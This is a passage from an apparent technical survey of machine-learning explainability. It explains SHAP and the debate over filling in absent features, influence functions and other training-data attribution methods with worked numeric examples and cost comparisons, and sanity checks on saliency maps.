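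SHAP values depend on more of the model than a gradient does, but (with independent filling-in, explained below) an applicant's SHAP values still depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact feature value with that applicant. A deep enough decision tree can match any finite set of other predictions without changing that average or those outputs. SHAP is therefore uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the user knows a maximum depth K. The proof that it is informative uses more data points than such a tree can have leaves. A tree can have 32 leaves at depth 5 but over a million at depth 20, so the result guarantees little for deep trees.

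Günther and colleagues also prove that the uninformative methods stay uninformative even if the user collects explanations for any finite number of data points. This standard is strict because it counts only what the user can conclude with certainty. Someone who thinks wildly irregular models are unlikely might still learn a lot from a hundred explanations, but the theory doesn't yet cover that case. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations are useful for debugging and exploring data. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend publishing information about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

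### Filling in the absent features

Shapley values require the model's output when some features are absent, but most models can't run with missing inputs. Suppose x₁ is 1 if a customer has used all their credit, and x₂ is 1 if the lender has sent them a warning about it. Half of the customers have both and half have neither. The model is f = x₁, so it doesn't use x₂. Computing Shapley values for a customer with both requires an output for the case where only x₂ is present, but f can't be evaluated without x₁.

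The marginal (or interventional) approach fills in x₁ with values drawn from all customers, regardless of x₂, and gives an average output of 1/2. The conditional approach accounts for the correlation between the features by drawing x₁ only from customers who also received a warning. All of them have used up their credit, so the output is 1.

| Features present | Output, independent | Output, correlated |
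|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley values of x₁ and x₂** | **1/2 and 0** | **1/4 and 1/4** |

When the data are correlated, the conditional approach gives the warning half the credit for a score that doesn't depend on it. The example is adapted from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, which doesn't use the story about warnings. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with the conditional approach and used independent filling-in only as an approximation. The 2019 paper argues that SHAP should be defined by independent filling-in instead.

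Their argument uses the distinction between observing a value and setting it. Anyone who observes that a customer received a warning can infer that the customer's credit is used up. But if someone types a 1 into the program's x₂ field, x₁ stays the same, and so does the output. In the notation of causal inference, the expected output after setting the features in a set S by hand is

E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

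where the remaining features keep their usual joint distribution. This is independent filling-in. Janzing and colleagues treat a customer's real characteristics and the numbers in the program's input fields as separate variables. They therefore need to assume only that the inputs cause the output, and nothing about what causes what in the customer's life.

The main objection to independent filling-in is that it creates people who don't exist, such as a customer with a warning and unused credit. Compare f = x₁ with another model, h = x₂. They give the same prediction for every real customer, but independent filling-in gives 1/2 and 0 for f, and 0 and 1/2 for h. This difference comes entirely from the models' predictions for impossible customers. Günther and colleagues prove a more general result: when all the data lie on a diagonal, the SHAP values give no information about predictions for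 real data. The conditional approach gives 1/4 and 1/4 for both models. It reflects only their predictions for real customers, which are identical, so it can't show which feature each model uses.

Other critics want attributions to reflect causes outside the computer. In its meta-review of a 2020 paper, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, describes a version of Shapley values that uses only combinations of features compatible with a causal diagram. Using up one's credit causes the warning, so x₁ would always come first. With the conditional approach, x₁ then gets 1/2 and x₂ gets 0, even for the model h, which reads only the warning. These values are a sensible account of how the customer came to have a high score, but they are wrong about what the program reads. According to the meta-review, the paper caused "a heated discussion", and it helped when its authors distinguished the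 causality of the prediction process from the causality of the data.

Correlated features also make rankings unstable. Training could easily produce either f or h, since they are equally accurate. A faithful ranking puts x₁ first for f and x₂ first for h, while a stable ranking would be the same for both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that under such conditions no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete all at once, where complete means ordering every pair of features. The proof checker Lean has verified the four-line proof. Stability matters little to an applicant who wants to know about the model that refused them. It should matter much more to a scientist who uses the ranking to learn which factors predict default, and who may have to accept ties between correlated features.

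Some features get credit no matter how the analyst fills in the absent ones. Suppose x₁ is a person's recorded debt, x₂ is the part they are about to pay off, and default depends only on the remaining debt. The best model is then x₁ − x₂. If x₂ is unrelated to the remaining debt, it has no association with default by itself, and statisticians call it a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) lists methods proven to credit such variables, including both kinds of SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients. The credit correctly reflects the model, which subtracts x₂, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that x₂ predicts default by itself.

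### Different methods for different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods all fit a linear formula to the model in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in how they measure the fit. The gradient uses a vanishingly small region around the input, SmoothGrad uses a cloud of noisy copies, and integrated gradients uses the line to a baseline of zero. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP use copies with features switched off, and weight them differently. The scheme doesn't cover DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM.

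No method is best in every neighbourhood. For the capped score from the previous section, min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at (1, 1), the gradient's formula is the constant 1, which is exactly right for small changes but wrong by 1 if both problems disappear. The Shapley formula, x₁/2 + x₂/2, is right if both disappear but wrong by 1/2 if only one does.

The general proof starts with the linear formula whose largest error over all inputs, d, is as small as possible. Any other linear formula must have an error of at least d somewhere, so there is always a neighbourhood where it fits the model poorly. If the model is itself linear, d is zero and the theorem implies no minimum error.

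Han and colleagues illustrated this with a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. They changed the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the prediction moved. When they replaced the features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Which method does best in a test that changes the input therefore depends partly on the kind of change.

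They propose choosing a method that exactly recovers a linear model. For continuous features, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights, over integrated gradients, which returns the weights times the inputs when the baseline is zero. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to predict the effect of changing an input, but it's less convincing for a bank that has to explain where a score came from.

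### The case against SHAP scores

The most sweeping criticism of Shapley values is based on formal logic. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argued that the values can give more importance to features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction than to relevant ones. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

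*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. If x₁ = 1, the output is 1. If x₁ = 0, the output is −1/2 when x₂ = 0 and 3/2 when x₂ = 1. All four inputs are equally likely, and the input to explain is (1, 1).

Fixing x₁ = 1 guarantees the output, so only x₁ is relevant. The average output is 3/4 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only x₁ fixed, 5/4 with only x₂ fixed, and 1 with both fixed. Adding x₁ first therefore raises the average by 1/4, and adding it second lowers it by 1/4, so its SHAP value is 0. The SHAP value of x₂ is 1/4. Because the features are independent, the two ways of filling in absent features give the same values, so choosing between them doesn't change this result.

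The arithmetic is right, and Létoffé and colleagues describe similar examples with continuous models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) also answers the objection that the result depends on which minimal sets one uses, since most of the examples have only one. Whether the scores are misleading is still open to dispute. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it is zero for a relevant feature or nonzero for an irrelevant one. But SHAP values divide up the difference between this output and the average, and x₂ affects that average through the cases where x₁ is 0. A reader who takes a SHAP value of 0 to mean that the feature didn't matter will be wrong about x₁. Someone might instead want to know why the output is 1/4 above average, but even then it's hard to see how they could use the 0.

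*The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes keeping Shapley's formula but redefining the game. In the version Létoffé and colleagues use, a set of features has a value of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. The example's scores become 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as the critics want. Létoffé and colleagues compared these corrected scores with ordinary SHAP on 11 datasets, using a 0-to-1 measure of overlap between top-five rankings. The average overlap was about 0.84 on a simple flower dataset, below 0.5 on most of the others, and 0 on images of handwritten digits. The comparison measures how much the two definitions disagree in practice, but not which one serves users better, because it treats the corrected scores as the standard.

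The corrected scores also have limits. Sufficiency must be guaranteed for every possible input, so a single combination of values that no applicant has can make a feature relevant. For complicated models, the software checks only a sample of inputs, which weakens the guarantee. Like ordinary Shapley values, the corrected scores at (1, 1) are 1/2 and 1/2 for both the capped score and the product x₁x₂, so they don't distinguish the two.

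### Asking the model directly

These results limit what someone can infer from the attributions alone, but someone who can run the model often doesn't need to rely on them. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly to answer it, which they show can work better than many more complicated attribution methods.

Some questions about a model can be answered with only a few hundred evaluations. Suppose a bank makes 300 random small changes to a refused applicant's record, and the model rejects every version. If 1 percent or more of such changes led to acceptance, the chance of seeing none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The bank can therefore tell the applicant with reasonable confidence that small changes of this kind will rarely help, even if it knows nothing about the model's structure.

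The bank still has to decide what counts as a small change. If it varies credit use and holds the other features fixed, it may test records that no real person could have. If it lets the other features change too, it has to assume how they depend on credit use. This is the same problem as with absent features, but the bank now has to make its choice explicit when it states the question.

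## Theory: how influence methods trace a prediction to training examples

The bank has to retrain the model to measure each leave-one-out effect, so measuring the effects of all 100,000 past borrowers would take 100,000 more training runs. Influence functions estimate these effects from a single trained model. Most other methods of training-data attribution either approximate influence functions or try to avoid their assumptions.

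### Reweighting one example

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how far a few unusual observations can move an estimate. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated influence as essentially the first derivative of the estimate. To find the influence of a value x, mix a small proportion t of x into the data and see how fast the estimate T changes:

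IF(x) = limit, as t → 0, of [T((1 − t)F + tδₓ) − T(F)] / t

F is the distribution of the data, and δₓ is a distribution with all its weight on x. For the mean, the influence of x is x minus the mean, so there is no limit to how much influence one extreme value can have. UBC's lecture notes *Estimates Viewed as Functionals* show that for the median of normally distributed data with a standard deviation of 1, every value above the median has an influence of about 1.25, however large it is.

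The early regression studies used datasets as small as 24 observations. Koh and Liang (2017) applied influence functions to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their derivation starts from the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n training examples, R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ).

1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ). The minimum moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ.
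2. The gradient is zero at the new minimum, so ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. For a small Δ, the first term is about ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of the average loss. Since θ̂ was the old minimum, ∇R(θ̂) is zero and only HΔ remains. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂).
4. Solving for the shift gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The loss on a query q changes by about the query's gradient times this shift, −ε∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).

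Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The predicted change in the query's loss is then

(1/n) × ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The last step works for any output that has a gradient. The refused loan applicant has no repayment outcome from which to compute a loss, so the bank can use the gradient of the applicant's log odds instead.

### The mean of four numbers

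Suppose the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single number θ, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − θ)². The best fit is the mean, 4. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, and the Hessian is 1. Removing the 10 should therefore move θ by (1/4) × (−6) = −1.5, to 2.5. Refitting without the 10 actually gives 2, the mean of the other three numbers.

For a query at 1, the loss is 4.5 and the gradient is 4 − 1 = 3, so the formula predicts a change of (1/4) × 3 × (−6) = −4.5. The loss actually falls by 4, from 4.5 to 0.5.

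| Example removed | Predicted fit | Actual fit | Predicted change in query's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.75 | 5 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.67 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4.33 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The formula gets the order and signs of the shifts right but underestimates their sizes, because it uses the curvature of all four examples when only three remain after a removal. UBC's notes give the exact weight for a removal as −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 here and moves the fit by −2. With thousands of examples, the underestimate is negligible.

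The formula also assumes that the query's loss changes linearly with the fit. At a fit of 2.5, the true loss would be 1.125, a fall of only 3.375. For the 10, the two errors partly cancel.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. Koh and Liang's basic score is the effect of adding weight to a training example. The 10 scores +18 because more weight on the 10 would raise the query's loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It also rescales the scores for each query, so they no longer give the size of the change.

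The same calculation works for altering an example, which is equivalent to removing the old version and adding the new one. Changing the 10 to a 9 should lower the fit by 0.25, and this prediction is exact because the curvature stays the same. Koh and Liang used this version of the formula to design imperceptible changes to training images. For 57 percent of the test images that a classifier had got right, they could reverse its prediction by altering just one of 1,800 training images.

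### What the Hessian adds

As in the small credit model, a training example's gradient measures how strongly the example pulls on the parameters, and it is large if the model fits the example badly. The query's gradient shows which parameter changes matter for the query. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much changing the parameters would increase the loss on the rest of the training data.

Suppose a model estimates average debt separately for urban and rural borrowers, using 90 urban records and 10 rural ones. Take one record from each group that is $1,000 above the group's average. Their gradients are equally large, but the Hessian has an entry of 0.9 for the urban parameter and 0.1 for the rural one. The formula predicts that removing the urban record lowers the urban estimate by about $11, and that removing the rural record lowers the rural estimate by $100. Without the Hessian, both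 predicted drops would be $10.

Koh and Liang showed the effect of the Hessian with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 seemed to help the model recognise a test image of a 7. When they included it, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful.

### Avoiding the inverse

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is a trillion entries for a million parameters. Computing and inverting the Hessian takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, where n is the number of training examples.

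Koh and Liang never write the matrix down. They compute H⁻¹ times the query's gradient once, and then multiply the result by the gradient of each training example. Software can multiply the Hessian by a given vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and there are methods that build up the inverse from such products. One is conjugate gradients, which goes through all the training data at every step. Another, LiSSA, uses the series

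H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

For a single parameter with a curvature of 0.5, the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2, the inverse of 0.5. The series requires scaling the loss so that the curvature isn't too large. Each new term needs one more multiplication, which can use a random training example instead of the whole dataset. Koh and Liang averaged 10 runs of 5,000 steps for a simple digit classifier with 55,000 training images.

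Thousands of steps per query are too many for a large language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) instead used an approximation of the curvature that is easy to invert, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

Their method builds on K-FAC, which treats each layer separately. The gradient of a layer's weights is a product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these two are statistically independent and that different layers don't interact, so it needs only two small matrices per layer. One describes how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the output gradients. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, inverting the full curvature matrix would take about 10¹⁸ operations. Inverting the two small matrices takes about 2 billion, and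 the bank would do it only once for all its queries.

The two matrices also define directions in the layer's parameter space, each with its own curvature. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each one with another pass through the training examples.

The training gradients also take a lot of computation, since every candidate text needs one. Grosse and colleagues processed dozens of queries together so they could compute each training gradient once and reuse it for every query. They also left out the attention layers and searched only part of the training data, so they probably missed some influential texts.

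Arnoldi iteration, another shortcut, keeps only the directions with the most curvature. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) found that, on a small language model, it gave poor estimates and took about 120 times as much computation as EK-FAC for each pair of examples. One likely reason for the poor estimates is that the inverse gives the most weight to directions of low curvature, which Arnoldi iteration drops.

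### Leaving out the Hessian, or shrinking the gradients

Gradient similarity, the method that needs the least compute, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and multiplies the two gradients. This gives the right answer in the mean example, where the Hessian is 1, but not for the urban and rural borrowers.

The dot product of two texts' gradients at a layer is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text. Each term multiplies the similarity of the layer's inputs at the two tokens by the similarity of the gradients at its outputs. A training text therefore scores highly if it gives the layer inputs similar to the other text's and training on it would correct the layer's outputs in a similar way. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this sum to speed up the calculation.

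Storing gradients is also a problem, because one gradient of a model with 110 billion parameters takes up more than 200 gigabytes. Random projection multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, while keeping the dot products between gradients roughly the same. TRAK applies one random matrix to the whole gradient. LoGRA projects each layer's inputs and output gradients separately, so it never has to write out the full gradient. In a 110-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest layers that Liu and colleagues analysed have about 400 million weights each. Projecting such a layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers each reduces its gradient to 4,096 numbers.

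TrackStar also compresses the gradients and then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared TrackStar with gradient similarity and K-FAC, scaling every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones would not dominate the rankings. Scores from the scaled gradients can rank training texts, but they no longer estimate how much the loss would change.

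### Following the training run

The methods so far use only the final model. TracIn uses several checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. A gradient step on example z with learning rate η changes the loss on query q by about −η∇L(q)·∇L(z). In the mean example, a step on the 10 with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the fit from 4 to 4.6. The estimated rise in the query's loss is 1.8, and the actual rise is 1.98. TracIn adds up the gradient products across checkpoints, so it needs a gradient for every training example at every checkpoint. It doesn't account for how later steps change the effect of earlier ones.

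Unrolled differentiation takes the later steps into account. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write it as a recursion for r, the rate at which the parameters change as z loses weight. If every step uses all the data, the recursion is

rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇L(z, θₜ)

The last term is the direct effect of z on the current step, and the first term carries forward its effect on earlier steps. Suppose the fit in the mean example is already 4 and training continues with a learning rate of 0.5. For the data point 10, r goes from 0 to −3, −4.5 and −5.25, and approaches −6. A quarter of −6 is −1.5, the influence function's prediction. LiSSA runs essentially the same recursion, with the parameters fixed at their final values.

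In real training, the Hessian changes at every step, so an exact calculation has to go through the whole run. MAGIC does this by differentiating through training, while SOURCE approximates how an example's effect passes through the later steps. Sindlinger and colleagues expected both to come closer to the leave-one-out effect than ordinary influence functions do, but left them out because they scale poorly to many queries.

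The formula also has to match the optimiser. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent, but developers train most language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives AdamW-influence, a version that also tracks an example's effect through those averages. Its running time is proportional to the number of training steps. It still makes a linear approximation at every step, and the errors grow with the learning rate and the number of steps that remain, so examples that appear early in a long run are the hardest to assess.

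Deng and colleagues estimate the effect of leaving an example out of one training step, with the rest of the run unchanged, including the starting parameters and data order. A bank that retrained from scratch without a borrower's record would usually change some of these conditions too.

### Training on subsets

Datamodels use retraining instead of derivatives. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data and fits a formula that predicts a model's output based on which examples were in its subset. ContextCite applies a similar method to the sentences in a prompt, but each trial takes only one run of the model instead of a whole training run.

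Data Shapley computes a Shapley value for each training example by averaging its contribution over subsets of the data. An exact calculation requires training a model on every subset, or about 10³⁰ models for a hundred examples. In-Run Data Shapley avoids retraining by dividing credit among the examples within a single training run.

The averaging helps when either of two documents is enough to teach the model a fact. Both then have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but Data Shapley splits the credit equally between them, just as Shapley values did for the capped score.

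### Starting from the query

The influence formula is symmetric, so swapping the query and the training example gives the same number. In the mean example, adding a small weight ε to the query at 1 lowers the fit by 3ε, which raises the loss on the training example at 10 by 18ε, matching the earlier score of 18.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, use this symmetry to avoid computing gradients for the training examples. Their method, DABGO, starts with a text the model generated. It takes ten gradient steps to make one copy of the model slightly better at predicting the text, and ten to make another copy slightly worse. It then compares each training example's loss under the two copies. Computing a loss takes less compute than computing a gradient, but DABGO has to go through the training data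 again for every new query. It also ranks examples by the absolute difference in loss, so a high score doesn't show whether an example made the text more or less likely.

### What is feasible in 2026

In the table, n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters.

| Method | Main cost | Use with large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | n training runs | spot checks only |
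| Exact influence function | np² + p³ operations | impossible |
| LiSSA | often thousands of gradient-sized steps per query, plus n gradients | very slow |
| Gradient similarity | n gradients | up to 110 billion parameters |
| TrackStar | one pass to fit the curvature, one to score | practical on samples of the data |
| K-FAC | one pass to fit, one to score | up to 110 billion parameters, with projection |
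| EK-FAC | two passes to fit, one to score | up to 110 billion parameters, with projection |
| TracIn | n gradients per checkpoint | practical if the developer saved checkpoints |
| MAGIC | differentiation through the whole run | short runs and few queries |
| AdamW-influence | proportional to the number of training steps | short runs, up to 7 billion parameters |
| Datamodels | many training runs | impractical |
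| Exact Data Shapley | 2ⁿ training runs | impossible |
| DABGO | 20 gradient steps and two losses per training example, for each query | tested on small models |

Liu and colleagues measured the speed of several methods on four H200 GPUs, using texts of 512 tokens. With projected gradients, EK-FAC processed 84 texts per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model. Two libraries that computed the curvature without projection ran out of memory before reaching 14 billion parameters.

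At 5.6 texts per second, scoring a trillion tokens of training data would take about 11 years. The measured speed includes the time spent fitting the curvature, so a long run would go somewhat faster, and a developer could use hundreds of processors. Most researchers, though, can realistically score only a sample. Sindlinger and colleagues scored about 5 million sentences, although their largest models had trained on 5.6 billion tokens.

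Methods that follow the training run are limited to much smaller jobs. Liu and colleagues tested AdamW-influence on a model with 7 billion parameters, their largest, but the run they analysed used only 512 texts of 128 tokens each. That is enough for a small fine-tuning job but far less than pretraining uses.

### What the formula computes in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and developers often stop training early. The loss may then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, so the inverse of the Hessian may not exist or may give a meaningless answer.

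The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as linear in the parameters and never has negative curvature. The damping term adds λ to the curvature in every direction. In the mean example, a damping of 0.5 would raise the curvature from 1 to 1.5 and reduce the predicted shift from 1.5 to 1.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what the formula estimates after such changes. They divided its difference from leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

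- Warm-start gap: the formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, but retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum.
- Proximity gap: damping keeps the parameters closer to their old values than retraining would.
- Non-convergence gap: if the original training stopped early, retraining to the minimum also includes the effect of training for longer.
- Linearisation error: the formula follows a straight line where the true response curves.
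- Solver error: LiSSA and similar methods only approximate the inverse.

For logistic regression, all five were small. For neural networks, the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference. Bae and colleagues argue that these gaps aren't errors in the calculation. They arise because the formula answers a different question, which they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It asks for the parameters that minimise

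(1/n) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

where θˢ are the trained parameters, finished or not. The term D measures how far each prediction moves from the trained model's prediction. The PBRF therefore raises the loss on z while keeping the other predictions, and the parameters, close to what they were.

Suppose training in the mean example had stopped early, at 5. Retraining to the minimum without the 10 would move the fit from 5 to 2. One unit of that change of 3 would come from finishing the training, since the fit would have reached 4 with all the data. The PBRF keeps 5 as its starting point and, with no damping, moves the fit to 3.33. The influence function predicts 3.75.

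Bae and colleagues removed 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of five networks that classified handwritten digits. The predicted changes in test loss had correlations between −0.55 and 0.45 with the changes from retraining from scratch, and between 0.81 and 0.99 with those from the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For one network, however, the rank correlation with the PBRF was only 0.52, which matters because people often use influence scores only to rank examples.

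The PBRF seems a reasonable target for a developer who wants to find mislabelled examples that affect the current model. It is less suitable for a past borrower who asks what the bank's model would be like if the bank had never used their record. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximations against the PBRF, but acknowledged that they had not examined how well the PBRF captures the training effects they wanted to understand. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations inside a network, such as the formation of complex circuits.

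### When every run gives a different model

Training a neural network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the batches are random. A single retrained model therefore can't show how much of a change came from removing an example and how much from chance.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat the trained model as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and define a training example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is removed. One version compares the average output with and without the example. Others compare the variance, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match the other. In a small regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction the most, while removing another changed the average only modestly but made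 the predictions vary much more between runs. An ordinary leave-one-out score could easily miss the second point.

This view offers another explanation for poor agreement with retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues write that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy". If removing an example changes the average output by a hundredth of the standard deviation between runs, detecting the change at two standard errors would take about 80,000 training runs with the example and another 80,000 without it.

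They also proved that influence functions can be justified without assuming a single minimum. If the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, training settles into a local minimum, and some further conditions hold, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function's answer plus a component along directions where the loss is flat. In a regression that predicted the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods' predictions reached about 90 percent late in training, and the flat component made almost no difference.

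The noise could explain some of the low correlations that Bae and colleagues found, since they compared each prediction with a single retrained model. The gaps due to damping and early stopping would remain even after averaging over many runs. The convergence proof also assumes long training, and it compares two derivatives, which describe the effect of slightly changing an example's weight. Removing the example completely may lead training to a different minimum.

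### Effects that belong to groups

An influence function predicts the effect of removing several examples by adding up their separate effects. In the mean example, it predicts that removing both the 3 and the 10 will move the fit to 2.75, but the fit actually moves to 1.5. For a mean, the predicted shift is always too small by the fraction of the data removed, so when half the data is removed, the prediction is half the true shift. The error is less predictable for neural networks. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply and the warm-start gap grew as they removed more examples. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) proposes adding second-order terms to make predictions for groups more accurate.

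Even exact leave-one-out effects can miss the combined effect of a group of training examples. Suppose a model predicts the majority outcome among seven similar borrowers, five of whom defaulted. Removing any one record leaves the prediction unchanged, so all seven have a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing four of the defaults reverses it. This problem is probably common in language models, because large text collections contain many documents that repeat the same facts.

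Koh and Liang left open how to handle a large group of training examples, such as all the patients from one hospital. For a single such group, retraining without it may be simplest. This takes a few training runs to average out the noise, regardless of the group's size, and a large group's effect should be easier to distinguish from chance than one person's.

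## Controlled tests: do feature attributions find the features a model uses?

Nobody knows exactly which features an ordinary neural network uses, so a wrong attribution can look as convincing as a right one. Controlled tests address this by creating cases where part of the answer is known beforehand. Researchers destroy what a network has learned, delete the features that a method ranks highest, or train a network to rely on something they have added to the data. They then check whether the attributions respond as they should. Unlike the impossibility theorems, which concern the worst case in a whole class of models, these tests show how the methods perform on particular networks.

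### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are removed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to fit more than 95 percent of them. These networks had memorised their training images and did no better than chance on new ones.

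The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced nearly the same map no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model.

The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input were mixed. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in a large classifier, the maps still showed the outline of a bird. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and the rank correlation with the original scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline survives because both methods multiply by the input. For a white digit on a black background, with black as the baseline, every background pixel scores zero whatever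 the weights are, so even a random network produces a map in the shape of the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the outcome depends on the task. If an image contains only a digit, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may reasonably highlight it too. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation each highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another.

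Passing the weight test may not be strong evidence that a map is right either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested passed, except those that modify the gradients during backpropagation. It also suggested that random weights may make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, a map could change simply because it has become noisier, even if the original map was wrong.

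### Deleting features and retraining

Another way to test a ranking is to delete the top-ranked pixels and see how far the network's accuracy falls. But accuracy may fall simply because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. To address this, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, also deleted the pixels from the training images and trained a new network on the result. They called this test ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For many popular methods, deleting the top-ranked pixels lowered accuracy no more than deleting random ones. Only some methods that combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image did better.

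Retraining causes a different problem, because the new model may not work like the old one. Suppose nearly every applicant with a late payment has also used up their credit, and the bank's model uses both facts. If the bank deletes the late-payment column and retrains, the new model can rely on credit use and be almost as accurate. ROAR would make the late payment look unimportant, although the original model used it. The test measures how well the remaining data can make up for the deleted features, which is more useful for studying the data than for explaining a particular refusal.

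### Planting a feature

Researchers can also decide in advance what the network will use. If they assign the labels so that only a planted mark predicts them, any network that beats guessing must be using the mark. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) controlled how much a model depended on particular features and measured how well several methods identified them. The methods were ineffective when the planted feature was not visible. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on text and found that a method's success depended on the task, the dataset and the kind of shortcut.

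In these experiments the researchers knew what to look for. Someone checking a real model usually doesn't.

### A shortcut nobody suspected

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether saliency maps can reveal a flaw that the model's user doesn't know about. In their hypothetical example, an engineer receives a finished model for reading X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

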